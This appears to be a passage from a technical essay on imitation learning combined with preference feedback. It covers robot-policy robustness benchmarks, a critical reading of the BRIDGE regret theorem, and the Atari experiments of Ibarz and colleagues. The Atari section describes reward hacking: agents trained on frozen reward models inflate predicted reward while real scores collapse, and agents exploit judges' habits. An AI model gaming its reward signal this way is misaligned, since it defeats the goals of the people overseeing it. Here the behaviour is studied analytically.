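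Adding the previous action as an input lowered the clone's average score from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant. These drops are smaller than the standard deviations of the scores with the extra input (1,491 and 1,968), and the extra input made almost no difference on several other tasks. The drops are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence that the clone used the shortcut.

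### Robot policies under changed conditions

Researchers now test imitation on much larger policies called vision-language-action models, which learn largely from demonstrations. These models take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements for a robot arm. A common benchmark, LIBERO, has four suites of ten simulated manipulation tasks, and the leading models succeed in more than 95% of its trials.

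In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models with one condition changed from the standard demonstrations. They moved the outside camera, changed the arm's starting pose, rearranged the objects, altered the lighting, or varied the background, image noise or wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | Objects rearranged | Lighting changed |
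|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 |

A high score on the unchanged tasks did not guarantee robustness. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT started within two points of each other, but when the camera was moved, UniVLA succeeded in 4.3% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 59.7%. Part of the reason is that OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the wrist, whose view stays the same when the outside camera moves. Without the wrist camera, its success rate fell to 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

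Adding objects to the table lowered the success of several models only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a great deal. Fei and colleagues infer that the models had partly memorized where the target usually stood.

They found that the models took a similar shortcut with instructions. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one suite, and its success fell a lot only on the suite of long tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup from the original task, success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to carry out the original task. If each training scene comes with one task, the picture alone is enough to predict the expert's actions, so cloning does not require the policy to use the instruction. This resembles the car that repeats its last action, since both policies rely on an input that predicts the recorded actions well but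 becomes unreliable when the policy is in use.

*LIBERO-PRO*, another benchmark from October 2025, is harsher and attributes scores above 90% largely to memorized mappings from the training set. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026), π0 succeeded in 88.5% of trials on ordinary LIBERO tasks but averaged 36.0% under the LIBERO-PRO changes. The paper's proposed method raised that average only to 40.5%. Some of the changes alter the task itself, so the average reflects both robustness and the ability to do something new.

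Models tested in 2026 do better, though not everywhere:

- π0.5, a successor to π0, scored 84.6% over all the LIBERO-Plus changes, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The model proposed in that paper lost less than two points to changes in lighting, background or image noise, but its success rate fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved.
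- ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, as *RoboSeed* (2026) found without any further training. It scored 94.9% under changed lighting but 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% from a new starting pose.
- The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2% of trials from new starting poses, where π0 had managed 6.6%. It scored only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects.

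The starting-pose result matters most for compounding error, since an arm that starts in an unusual position is in much the same situation as one that drifted there. A policy that succeeds in 96.2% of these trials must often act sensibly in positions from which no demonstration began. Policies therefore often fail outside their demonstrations, but not always, and their design makes a large difference. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that many policies output movements in fixed room coordinates, so reaching for the same cup from the left and from the right requires very different outputs. The paper's policy uses coordinates that depend on what it observes, and it scored 66.0% from new starting poses and 69.7% with a moved camera.

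*RoboSeed* warns that the categories of change differ in difficulty, so a low camera score may partly reflect larger changes to the camera than to the lighting. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) makes comparison easier by applying each change at three levels of severity. As the camera shift increased, the model GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 63%, 46% and 29% of trials. Its success rate showed no clear decline across the three levels of brightness change (62%, 66.5% and 61%). Averages also hide how uneven the failures are. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in more than 80% of trials under 11 of 22 fixed changes to one suite, and in none under seven others.

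### Causes of failure and their remedies

A success rate measures how often a robot succeeds, but not why it fails. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, which could happen because the robot misjudged the cup's position, chose an unsuitable grasp or moved too late. Failures in the robustness tests can also have several causes. When the experimenter moves the camera, the policy's first action may be wrong because the image is unfamiliar. Or the first action may be nearly right, but small errors may then carry the arm into states that no demonstration covers. The policy may also have relied on a misleading feature, such as the place in the image where the target usually appeared.

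To separate the effect of the new view from that of compounding error, one could render the expert's recorded states from the new camera position and compare the policy's actions with the expert's. If the policy is wrong in those states, the changed view is the cause. If it is nearly right there but fails when it runs on its own, its errors are compounding. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* partly makes this separation by testing changes present from the start separately from disturbances while the robot is acting, and by analyzing recovery.

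Adding demonstrations recorded under changed conditions can fix the failures those conditions cause. For example, a policy can learn what to do from several camera positions if it trains on recordings from each. Broad pretraining may provide some of this robustness without the extra demonstrations. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports good robustness from a model trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, and attributes this to the vision-language model on which the policy is built.

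Feedback on a policy's own behavior doesn't necessarily help when conditions change. RIPT-VLA, one of the models that Fei and colleagues tested, was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. It scored 58.3% with a moved camera and 36.7% from a new starting pose, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT. The comparison wasn't controlled, but the result is what one would expect if the attempts took place under the original conditions. The same limit should apply to preference comparisons of such attempts.

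A policy that relies on a misleading feature needs demonstrations in which that shortcut fails. If it ignores instructions, the demonstrations can include different tasks in the same scene. If it memorizes positions, the target can be moved between recordings. More recordings of the original kind would leave the shortcut just as accurate. The habit of repeating the last action is harder to break this way, because good drivers do keep braking once they have started. The policy needs examples in which the previous action was wrong and the expert changed it, and the most direct way to get them is to let the policy drive and correct it. Spencer and colleagues note that policies often need the previous action as an input to act smoothly, so removing it isn't always an option.

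More ordinary demonstrations reduce how often a policy strays, but they don't teach it how to return from states it reaches through its own errors. Engineers can supply some of the missing corrections in advance, as Pomerleau did with shifted camera images. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a robot that climbs stairs using a laser scanner. It computes what the scanner would have seen from positions slightly off the recorded path and pairs each view with a route back. This covers only positions within a set safety margin of the path. Beyond that margin, someone has to find out where the policy goes and then supply the right action, a reward or a preference comparison for what it does there.

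The policy's confidence may not indicate when it needs that feedback. Dong and colleagues trained a network to predict a route and its uncertainty about that route. On the training data, the predicted uncertainty matched the size of the errors. On test data, the network was overconfident because it had learned to estimate uncertainty from its small errors in familiar places. They therefore rescaled the uncertainty using separate calibration data, which works only if the errors on that data resemble those the robot will make in use.

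## What proofs say about adding preference comparisons

Preference comparisons can supply corrections that the demonstrations lack, but only if the learner tries something new, and some of what it tries will be bad. Theorists measure that cost as regret. In each round, the learner runs two policies once each and a judge says which trajectory was better. If s(π) is the average utility of policy π's trajectories and π* is the best policy, the regret after T rounds is

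$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)}{2} \right]$$

If the best policy has a utility of 10 and the learner tries policies worth 9 and 7, the round adds 2 to the total. Macuglia and colleagues derive a bound on this total that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. They build on an earlier analysis of learners that have no demonstrations.

### Learning from comparisons alone

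That earlier analysis, *Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2023), uses the linear utility from the lane-keeping example, with d features, so the learner only has to find d weights. The learner represents each policy by the average features of its trajectories, φ(π).

After some answers, the learner has an estimate of the weights and a region around it that contains the true weights with high probability. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that the judge's answers have covered and wide in the others. A matrix V keeps the record:

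$$V_t = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_{\ell < t} x_\ell x_\ell^\top$$

Here x_ℓ is the difference between the features of the two clips in round ℓ, and κλI is a starting value that makes the matrix invertible. If the average features of two policies differ by x, the learner's uncertainty about their utility gap is proportional to

$$\lVert x \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}$$

Suppose the two features are the distance beyond the line and the jerkiness of the steering, and V starts as the identity matrix. After 100 comparisons of clips that differ by 1 in distance and not at all in jerkiness, the diagonal entries of V are 101 and 1. The uncertainty is then about 0.1 for two policies that differ by 1 in distance, but still 1 for two that differ by 1 in jerkiness.

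The learner discards a policy once another is estimated to be better by more than the uncertainty in the estimate. From the remaining policies, it picks the pair whose utility gap is most uncertain. The best policy is very probably still among those remaining, so the loss in any round is at most a multiple of that pair's uncertainty, and a round with a large loss also gives the learner a lot of information.

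With a single feature that always differs by 1, the uncertainty after t comparisons is about 1/√t. Summed over rounds, this uncertainty is 18.6 after 100 rounds and 38.6 after 400, so four times as many rounds roughly double the total. Saha and colleagues prove regret of order √T over T rounds in general, even when the learner must also estimate the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action).

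In the first round, however, the learner has not ruled out any policies, so its candidates include some that steer off the road. It also favors comparing pairs that differ widely. BRIDGE uses demonstrations to narrow the candidates before it requests the first comparison.

### How BRIDGE narrows the search

BRIDGE begins by cloning the expert with the log-loss formula given earlier. It also estimates the dynamics by counting transitions. If the expert took an action in some state 40 times and reached the middle of the lane on 30 of those occasions, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.75.

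It then keeps only the policies that behave much like the clone. Macuglia and colleagues measure similarity by the Hellinger distance D between the probabilities P(τ) and Q(τ) that two policies give to each trajectory τ:

$$D^2(P, Q) = 1 - \sum_{\tau} \sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}$$

The distance is 0 if the two policies produce the same trajectories equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. (Some authors use a version that is √2 times larger, so its maximum is √2.)

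For two deterministic policies under the same dynamics, D² is the probability that an episode reaches a state in which they would act differently. This is because the policies produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities until they disagree, and have no trajectories in common afterwards. The candidate set contains every policy within a radius r of the clone, so a radius of 0.3 includes policies that depart from the clone in up to 9% of episodes.

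The online stage repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all the answers so far, and discard policies that are clearly worse than another candidate.
2. Choose the pair of remaining policies that maximizes

$$\gamma_t \lVert \phi(\pi^1) - \phi(\pi^2) \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} + b_t(\pi^1) + b_t(\pi^2)$$

3. Run each policy once and ask the judge which trajectory was better.
4. Add the comparison to V and the observed transitions to the counts.

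The first part of the formula is the uncertainty about the judge's preference, scaled by γₜ. The bonus b(π) measures uncertainty about the dynamics along the policy's path. Each step adds an amount proportional to 1/√N, up to a cap, where N is the number of times that action appears in that state across the demonstrations and online trials combined. A hundred times as many observations reduce this amount to a tenth. After T rounds, BRIDGE returns the remaining policy with the highest estimated utility.

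As printed, the algorithm draws the clips from the estimated dynamics. Such clips would make the online stage harmless but add no information about how the environment behaves. The theorem measures regret under the true dynamics, so the clips presumably have to come from real trials.

### The regret theorem

Let γ_min be the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. The main theorem of Macuglia and colleagues is that, with high probability,

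$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tilde{O}\left( \sqrt{T \log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}} \right)$$

The symbol Õ hides constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. The demonstrations enter in two ways.

One way demonstrations help is by shrinking the candidate set. Its radius falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so any two candidates have similar average features and therefore similar utilities. The learner then can't lose much in a round, whichever pair it picks, and this produces the logarithm in the bound. With 10,000 demonstrations and T = 100 rounds, the preference part of the bound is about 1, compared with 10 for √T. With only 10 demonstrations it is 15.5, which is no visible gain. The demonstrations help clearly only when they outnumber the rounds.

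The demonstrations also give the learner initial information about the dynamics. If the expert visits a state-action pair with probability at least γ_min, about nγ_min or more of the n demonstrations will contain that pair, so its bonus starts small.

Macuglia and colleagues conclude that good demonstrations can make the regret from preference learning arbitrarily small. They mean that, for a fixed number of rounds, the bound on regret falls to zero as the number of demonstrations, n, grows.

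The appendix contains other versions of the result, some of them inconsistent. For known dynamics, Macuglia and colleagues state a bound without the factor √T and suggest that regret could stop growing. Their proof introduces √T through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality but drops it in the last line. With the factor restored, the bound grows like the preference part of the main theorem. For unknown dynamics, the detailed theorem has an extra term of order √T/n^(1/4), which the main text omits. A supporting lemma instead gives this term as T/n^(1/4), which grows linearly with the number of rounds.

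### The size of the guaranteed set

The theorem depends on the candidate set containing the expert. For S states, A actions and a failure probability of δ, Macuglia and colleagues guarantee this with probability at least 1 − δ if the radius is

$$r = \alpha + \beta \left( 1 + \sqrt{H + 2H\alpha/\gamma_{\min}} \right)$$

$$\alpha = \sqrt{4S \ln(2A/\delta)/n}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{4S^2 A \ln(2nH/\delta)/n}$$

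One of their test environments is a four-by-four gridworld with 16 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 10. For 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 0.1, α is 0.54 and β is 7.9. Even without the γ_min term, the radius is

$$0.54 + 7.9 \times (1 + \sqrt{10}) \approx 33.4$$

The distance between two policies is at most 1, or √2 under the other convention, so the guaranteed set contains every policy, including those that head straight for the penalty squares. A γ_min of 0.01 would raise the radius to about 270. Without the γ_min term, bringing the radius below 1 would take about 1.8 million demonstrations in a world with 16 squares.

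Nearly all of this comes from β, the allowance for errors in the dynamics. If the dynamics were known, the radius in the appendix would be 0.61 for the same 1,000 demonstrations. That radius would restrict the policy, but only loosely, since a deterministic policy could still depart from the clone in up to 38% of episodes.

The experiments must have used a much smaller radius than the theorem gives. Macuglia and colleagues don't report the radius they used for the gridworld, but with 1,000 demonstrations their filter kept only 8% of the policies, which is impossible with a radius of 1 or more. The radius may also have varied between experiments. With 10 demonstrations, 99.9% of policies remained in a test of the filter, but fewer than about 50 of 500,000 sampled policies remained in the main gridworld experiment. For continuous tasks, the team replaced the Hellinger distance with the distance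 between average features and tried several radii.

On this gridworld, the theorem's radius excludes no policies, so BRIDGE is preference-only learning that starts with some knowledge of the dynamics. Choosing a smaller radius by trial is a reasonable way to build a working system, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a radius small enough to exclude any policies will keep the expert's. If the expert's policy is excluded, the judge's answers can't restore it, because BRIDGE searches only within the remaining set.

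### Comparison with running the clone unchanged

An engineer could also skip the comparisons and run the clone for all T rounds. For a deterministic expert, the cloning bound from Foster and colleagues makes the total loss of order T/n. BRIDGE's bound is lower only if both of its parts are lower than that. Apart from constants and logarithms, this requires

$$T > n^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad T > \frac{n}{\gamma_{\min}}$$

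The table sets all hidden factors to 1, with 100 demonstrations and a γ_min of 0.01.

| Rounds T | Bound for the clone, T/n | Bound for BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 315 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,147 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,035 |

The lines cross at about 136,000 comparisons. A γ_min of 0.01 is also high for a noisy environment. If the expert reaches some state only after three independent slips, each with a probability of 0.05, then γ_min is at most 1 in 8,000, and the second condition alone requires at least 800,000 rounds.

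Once T exceeds n², the ratio T/n exceeds n, so the logarithm in BRIDGE's bound is greater than 1 and the preference part is again of order √T, as it is for a learner without demonstrations. In terms of T and n, the theorem therefore never shows a clear advantage over both cloning and preference-only learning at once. A smaller advantage remains possible, because the demonstrations still make the dynamics easier to learn and the √T bound omits logarithmic factors.

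The inconsistent term in the appendix also affects whether BRIDGE's bound can be lower than the clone's. If the term is √T/n^(1/4), it falls below T/n once T exceeds n^1.5, so it doesn't change the conditions. If it is T/n^(1/4), BRIDGE's bound is never lower.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, and BRIDGE may do far better than its bound. With known dynamics, it provably does. The candidate set has radius r, so any two deterministic policies in it are at most 2r apart and act differently in at most a fraction 4r² of episodes. Since r is proportional to 1/√n, this fraction is proportional to 1/n. If the set contains the expert, every policy in it loses at most order 1/n per round, and BRIDGE's regret is at most order T/n, like the clone's. The larger figures in the table come from an analysis that doesn't use this argument.

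BRIDGE also compares better with cloning when the expert acts somewhat randomly, as people do. The cloning bound is then of order T/√n. If BRIDGE's bound kept the same form for random policies, which would take some extra work to show, it would be lower than the cloning bound once T exceeded the order of both n and 1/γ_min. With 100 demonstrations and a γ_min of 0.01, that means hundreds of comparisons instead of more than 100,000.

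### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the judge's utility to be exactly linear in the chosen features, and it measures regret by that same utility. If the features leave out how far the car is beyond the line, a policy that drives on the shoulder may therefore have no regret. Like the cloning bound, the theorem requires the candidate policies to include the expert, but it also requires the candidate dynamics to include the true dynamics.

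Macuglia and colleagues also make a stronger assumption, that the demonstrator is already optimal. This is easy to miss because it is in the notation, where π* stands for both the expert who gave the demonstrations and the policy that the judge likes best. Under this assumption, the clone's only faults are copying errors, which more demonstrations would also reduce. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a driver with a bad habit that passengers could help to correct.

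If the demonstrator is worse than the judge's ideal policy, a tight candidate set may exclude that policy. Suppose the best remaining policy is worth 0.5 less per drive. Then regret is at least 500 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to T. A wider set avoids this but gives up the benefit of the demonstrations. Macuglia and colleagues cite an earlier result in which pre-training on a non-expert's data gave no statistical advantage, in a setting where the learner could observe the true reward.

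Off-support states matter most directly when estimating the dynamics. The transition counts come from an expert who never drove on the shoulder, so they contain no information about how the car handles there, and every guess about those transitions has the same likelihood. Macuglia and colleagues acknowledge these states when they bound the bonuses, but set them aside, arguing that an optimal policy doesn't visit them. But the regret includes the policies BRIDGE tries while learning, and those may well visit them.

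### Whether a search near the clone can reach its blind spots

Macuglia and colleagues justify the constraint mainly on safety grounds. A policy that learns from scratch can damage hardware or lose users' trust long before it becomes useful. Demonstrations show which behavior is acceptable, so a search near the clone should avoid very bad policies while the judge's answers refine the rest.

If the policies are deterministic, a candidate within Hellinger distance r of the clone acts exactly like it in all but at most r² of episodes, so its rate of harmful episodes exceeds the clone's by at most r². When r is 0.1, that is at most one extra harmful episode in 100. The estimate depends only on what happens before the candidate first departs from the clone, where the demonstrations provide data. For policies that randomize, the limit at the same radius is weaker, about 14 extra harmful episodes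 in 100, and a learner that starts from scratch has no such limit.

But r² limits only how often a candidate departs from the clone, not how much harm those departures cause. A policy that drives off a bridge in 1% of episodes is closer to the clone than one that changes lanes slightly early in 10%. BRIDGE runs 2,000 episodes over 1,000 rounds, so a radius of 0.1 (r² = 0.01) still allows 20 extra harmful episodes.

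The radius also limits how much new behavior the judge sees. With a radius of 0.1, at most about 2 of the 200 clips from 100 rounds would show the car doing anything the clone would not have done. A smaller radius makes the search safer but slows the discovery of new behavior by the same factor.

BRIDGE can fail to distinguish policies A and B from the lane-keeping example, which differ only on the shoulder. If the car never leaves the lane in the estimated dynamics, the distance between A and B is zero and their average features are the same. BRIDGE then keeps both or discards both, and by its estimates, comparing them would provide no information. They may become distinguishable only after a real drive takes the car onto the shoulder.

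BRIDGE's selection rule does encourage such a drive. An action that no driver took in a given state has the largest possible bonus, so the rule favors candidates that steer in untested ways. Such steering could expose the blind spot, but it is also what the constraint was meant to prevent. The radius determines whether the bonus or the constraint prevails, and the theorem is not a useful guide to setting it.

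The linear utility may reduce the need for such trials. If the judge prefers clips in which the car stays closer to the middle, the learner gives distance from the middle a negative weight, which also lowers the score of the shoulder. The learner could then rate the shoulder as bad before driving there, but it still wouldn't have learned how to steer back on gravel.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) reports a similar problem even without such a constraint: existing preference-based methods explore poorly and often settle too early on inferior policies. Keeping the search close to the clone could make this worse when the clone is bad, but it could also help by removing useless candidates.

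Low regret does not guarantee few accidents. If each accident reduces utility by c and nothing offsets the loss, the expected number of accidents is at most twice the regret divided by c. With a regret of 100 and a c of 10, the limit is 20 accidents. For a given regret, a larger c lowers this limit, but in the Bradley–Terry model it also implies that the judge makes fewer mistakes, because the error rate depends on the utility gap. With a gap of 10, the judge prefers the crash about once in 22,000 comparisons.

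Large utility gaps also weaken the theorem, so it guarantees less about accidents when the utility can represent more severe ones. The detailed bound includes a factor κ, which describes how flat the logistic curve becomes at the largest allowed utilities. This factor is at least 150 if the worst trajectory is 10 units below the best, and at least 22,000 if it is 20 units below.

### Limiting actions, or exploring without a limit

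BRIDGE limits how often a whole trajectory departs from the clone's. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, restrict individual actions instead. Their method, PRC, fits a reward model to recorded data and then optimizes a policy that may choose only actions the data support. They argue that the reward model is unreliable on unsupported actions, so a policy can earn a high score for bad behavior (reward hacking), and that allowing these actions also makes the optimization harder.

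The two limits can allow different policies. Suppose the recordings come from several drivers, including one who enters bends well and another who leaves them well. PRC could combine the two habits because each action has support, even if the combined policy differs from a clone on every drive. BRIDGE with a small radius would exclude that policy. But if the recordings contain no driving on the shoulder, PRC has no supported action to choose there, so it can only try to keep the car off the shoulder. Xu and colleagues' evidence is experimental and comes from datasets of simulated robot control.

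*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to BRIDGE. Its algorithm, PSPL, also starts from recorded data, but uses preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. These comparisons may be biased, come from a poor judge, or concern behavior unlike what the learner will meet. PSPL therefore treats them as a starting point that the answers to further questions can overturn, whereas BRIDGE permanently discards whatever lies outside its candidate set.

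PSPL keeps probability distributions over possible reward models and possible dynamics. It adapts top-two Thompson sampling, which draws one possibility at random, finds the best option under it, and compares that option with the best one under another draw. Two options that both have a fair chance of being the best are worth comparing, even if neither resembles the recorded behavior.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove a guarantee about simple regret, which measures how much worse the final policy is than the best one and ignores losses during learning. If a learner spends 1,000 rounds on policies that are each 1 unit worse than the best and then picks the best one, its simple regret is zero, while the regret that Macuglia and colleagues bound, which adds up the losses from every round, is 1,000. Ignoring those losses makes sense for image generation, one of the tasks on which Agnihotri and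 colleagues tested PSPL, because a bad picture wastes only a moment of the judge's time. It also makes sense for a car trained in a simulator, if the simulated road shoulder is enough like the real one.

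## Simulation experiments that combine demonstrations with preferences

Researchers combined demonstrations with preference comparisons years before Macuglia and colleagues proved their bound. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games using recordings of a person playing and comparisons between short clips. Most of the agents played better than a policy trained only to imitate the recordings, but some learned to earn high scores from the reward model while playing badly.

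### Nine Atari games

Atari games suit this kind of test because each one keeps a score. Ibarz and colleagues hid the score from the agent, but they could still use it to answer preference queries with a program and to measure how well the trained agent played.

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. The team trained an agent on these recordings, let it play, and cut its play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each. A judge compared up to 500 randomly chosen pairs of clips, and the team trained a reward model on the answers. The agent then played for 50 million steps, which would take more than five weeks at normal speed, and learned by reinforcement, with the reward model's predictions as its reward. Meanwhile, the judge compared clips of the agent's latest behavior, and the team kept retraining the reward model. The full schedule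 had 6,800 comparisons, which take a person about nine hours. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many.

The agent learned a value Q(s, a) for each action, which estimates the future reward after taking it. In every recorded state, an extra loss rewarded agreement with the expert:

$$J_E = \max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + m(a) \right] - Q(s,a^E)$$

Here a^E is the expert's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.7, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero only when the value of the expert's action is at least 1 higher than that of any alternative. This loss applied throughout training, but only to recorded states. In other states, the agent depended mainly on the reward model.

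The reward model scored each frame, and a clip's utility was the sum of its 25 scores. Ibarz and colleagues fitted these utilities with the Bradley–Terry model, but assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. They therefore replaced each predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. One answer can then add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss, so a few mistakes can't distort the reward model much.

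The experiments compared imitation alone, preferences alone, the two combined, and the combination with automatic labels. The automatic labels came from pairing each of the imitation-trained policy's first clips with a random demonstration clip and recording the demonstration as better. With the full schedule, this added 1,000 comparisons without any work for the judge.

The table gives average scores. For the third and fourth columns, a program judged 6,800 comparisons. The agents in the last column learned from the same demonstrations and the game's real score.

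| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences alone | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
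| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

The combined method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games according to the paper's abstract, but in every game except Private Eye according to the results section. The discussion gives seven as the count for runs with only about 1,000 comparisons, so the eighth win presumably took more feedback. In six games, the combined method won in every version that the team tried.

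Beating the clone often didn't require playing well, however. In six of the nine games, the agents in the fourth column scored well below the person whose play they had copied. In Seaquest, preferences couldn't convey how much more some events were worth than others, because a judge gives the same answer whether the better clip is ahead by 1 point or by 90. The agent kept shooting enemies instead of taking rescued divers to the surface.

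### Games where one kind of feedback failed

Demonstrations helped a great deal in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly. In Q*bert, agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored agents trained on 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge because an untrained agent almost never scores there. In nearly every pair of clips, neither clip shows any points, so the judge calls them equal. The loss on such an answer is lowest when the reward model gives both clips the same utility. After thousands of these answers, the model predicts much the same reward everywhere, which gives the agent no incentive to leave the part of the game it has already reached. The next clips are then no more informative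 than the last. Demonstrations help by taking the agent to places where it can score.

On Private Eye, training on preferences made agents that had started from demonstrations much worse. Ibarz and colleagues note that imitation is hard to beat on this game even with access to the real score, and that few comparisons are informative because rewards are rare. They also regularly rescaled the reward model's predictions to a standard deviation of 0.05 over the judged clips, which may have made the problem worse. If most answers are "equal", the raw predictions hardly vary, and rescaling would inflate small errors to the size of real rewards. Training on those errors would then make the agent lose good behavior it had copied. Automatic labels largely solved the problem, probably because they gave the model a thousand clear contrasts between the expert's play and the clone's.

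In Enduro, by contrast, the demonstrator drove poorly, and agents without demonstrations scored 1,600, compared with 1,200 for those with demonstrations and automatic labels. In Breakout, the best strategy is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall of bricks. The demonstrator never did this, so labels that always favored the demonstrations hurt performance.

The team also tried removing the imitation loss gradually during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. No single setting suited every game. Choosing one for a new task requires knowing whether the demonstrator was any good, as does choosing BRIDGE's radius.

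The agents depended heavily on familiar images. The team had accidentally covered the score slightly differently in the recordings than in the live games. This mismatch did not affect the game itself, but it reduced the agents' scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The team tried to make the agents more robust by adding noise and stronger regularization, but this only lowered performance.

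### Human judges with their own goals

In some runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning replaced the program as judge. Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Agents trained on the contractors' judgments scored about as well as those trained on the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

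Random mistakes explain part of this. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong. When the team added errors at similar rates to the program's answers, performance dropped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge but only slightly in most other games.

The judges' consistent habits did more damage in Pong and Breakout. They valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. To encourage exploration, they also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behavior.

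More comparisons from the same judges would not remove these habits. But the game's score isn't the only reasonable standard. A judge who dislikes deaths may well prefer a passive character to a reckless one, so some of the lower scores reflect a different goal rather than a failure to learn.

### How agents exploited the reward model

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took those from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, although a fixed model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their actual score collapsed, because they had found behavior to which the model assigned too much reward.

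The frozen reward models had learned from comparisons of the earlier agents' behavior. A new agent plays differently and reaches states that no judge has compared, where the model has to extrapolate. Like the cloned policy, the reward model may be accurate near its training data but not elsewhere. Reinforcement learning makes this weakness worse because it trains the agent to seek whatever the model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. This is the reward hacking that Xu and colleagues designed PRC to avoid.

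The exploits didn't last when the judge kept comparing clips during training. Once an agent used a loophole often enough for it to appear in the clips, the judge could mark it down and the reward model would adjust. Performance still dipped at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the judge's answers contained errors, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

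But the repair can be slow. The team asked for fewer comparisons as training went on, and by the end of the full schedule the judge saw only about ten clips for every 100,000 steps. At that rate, if an exploit takes up 1% of the agent's time, the judge first sees it after about a million steps on average, or more than 18 hours of play. The delay does no harm in a game, but a car that had discovered an exploit that involved driving on the shoulder would keep driving there in the meantime.

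These experiments also can't show whether demonstrations reduce trial and error. The team compared the setups after 50 million steps each and found that demonstrations typically halved the human effort required, but they didn't count how often an agent crashed or died during training.

### BRIDGE on four simulated tasks

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four smaller tasks. A program again acted as judge, using the true reward.

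| Task | Description | Steps per episode | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Move between five states; 30% of actions lead to a random wrong state | 8 | 2 |
| Gridworld | Cross a 4 × 4 grid to a goal worth 10, avoiding four squares worth −1 each | 10 | 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a random target | 50 | 20 |
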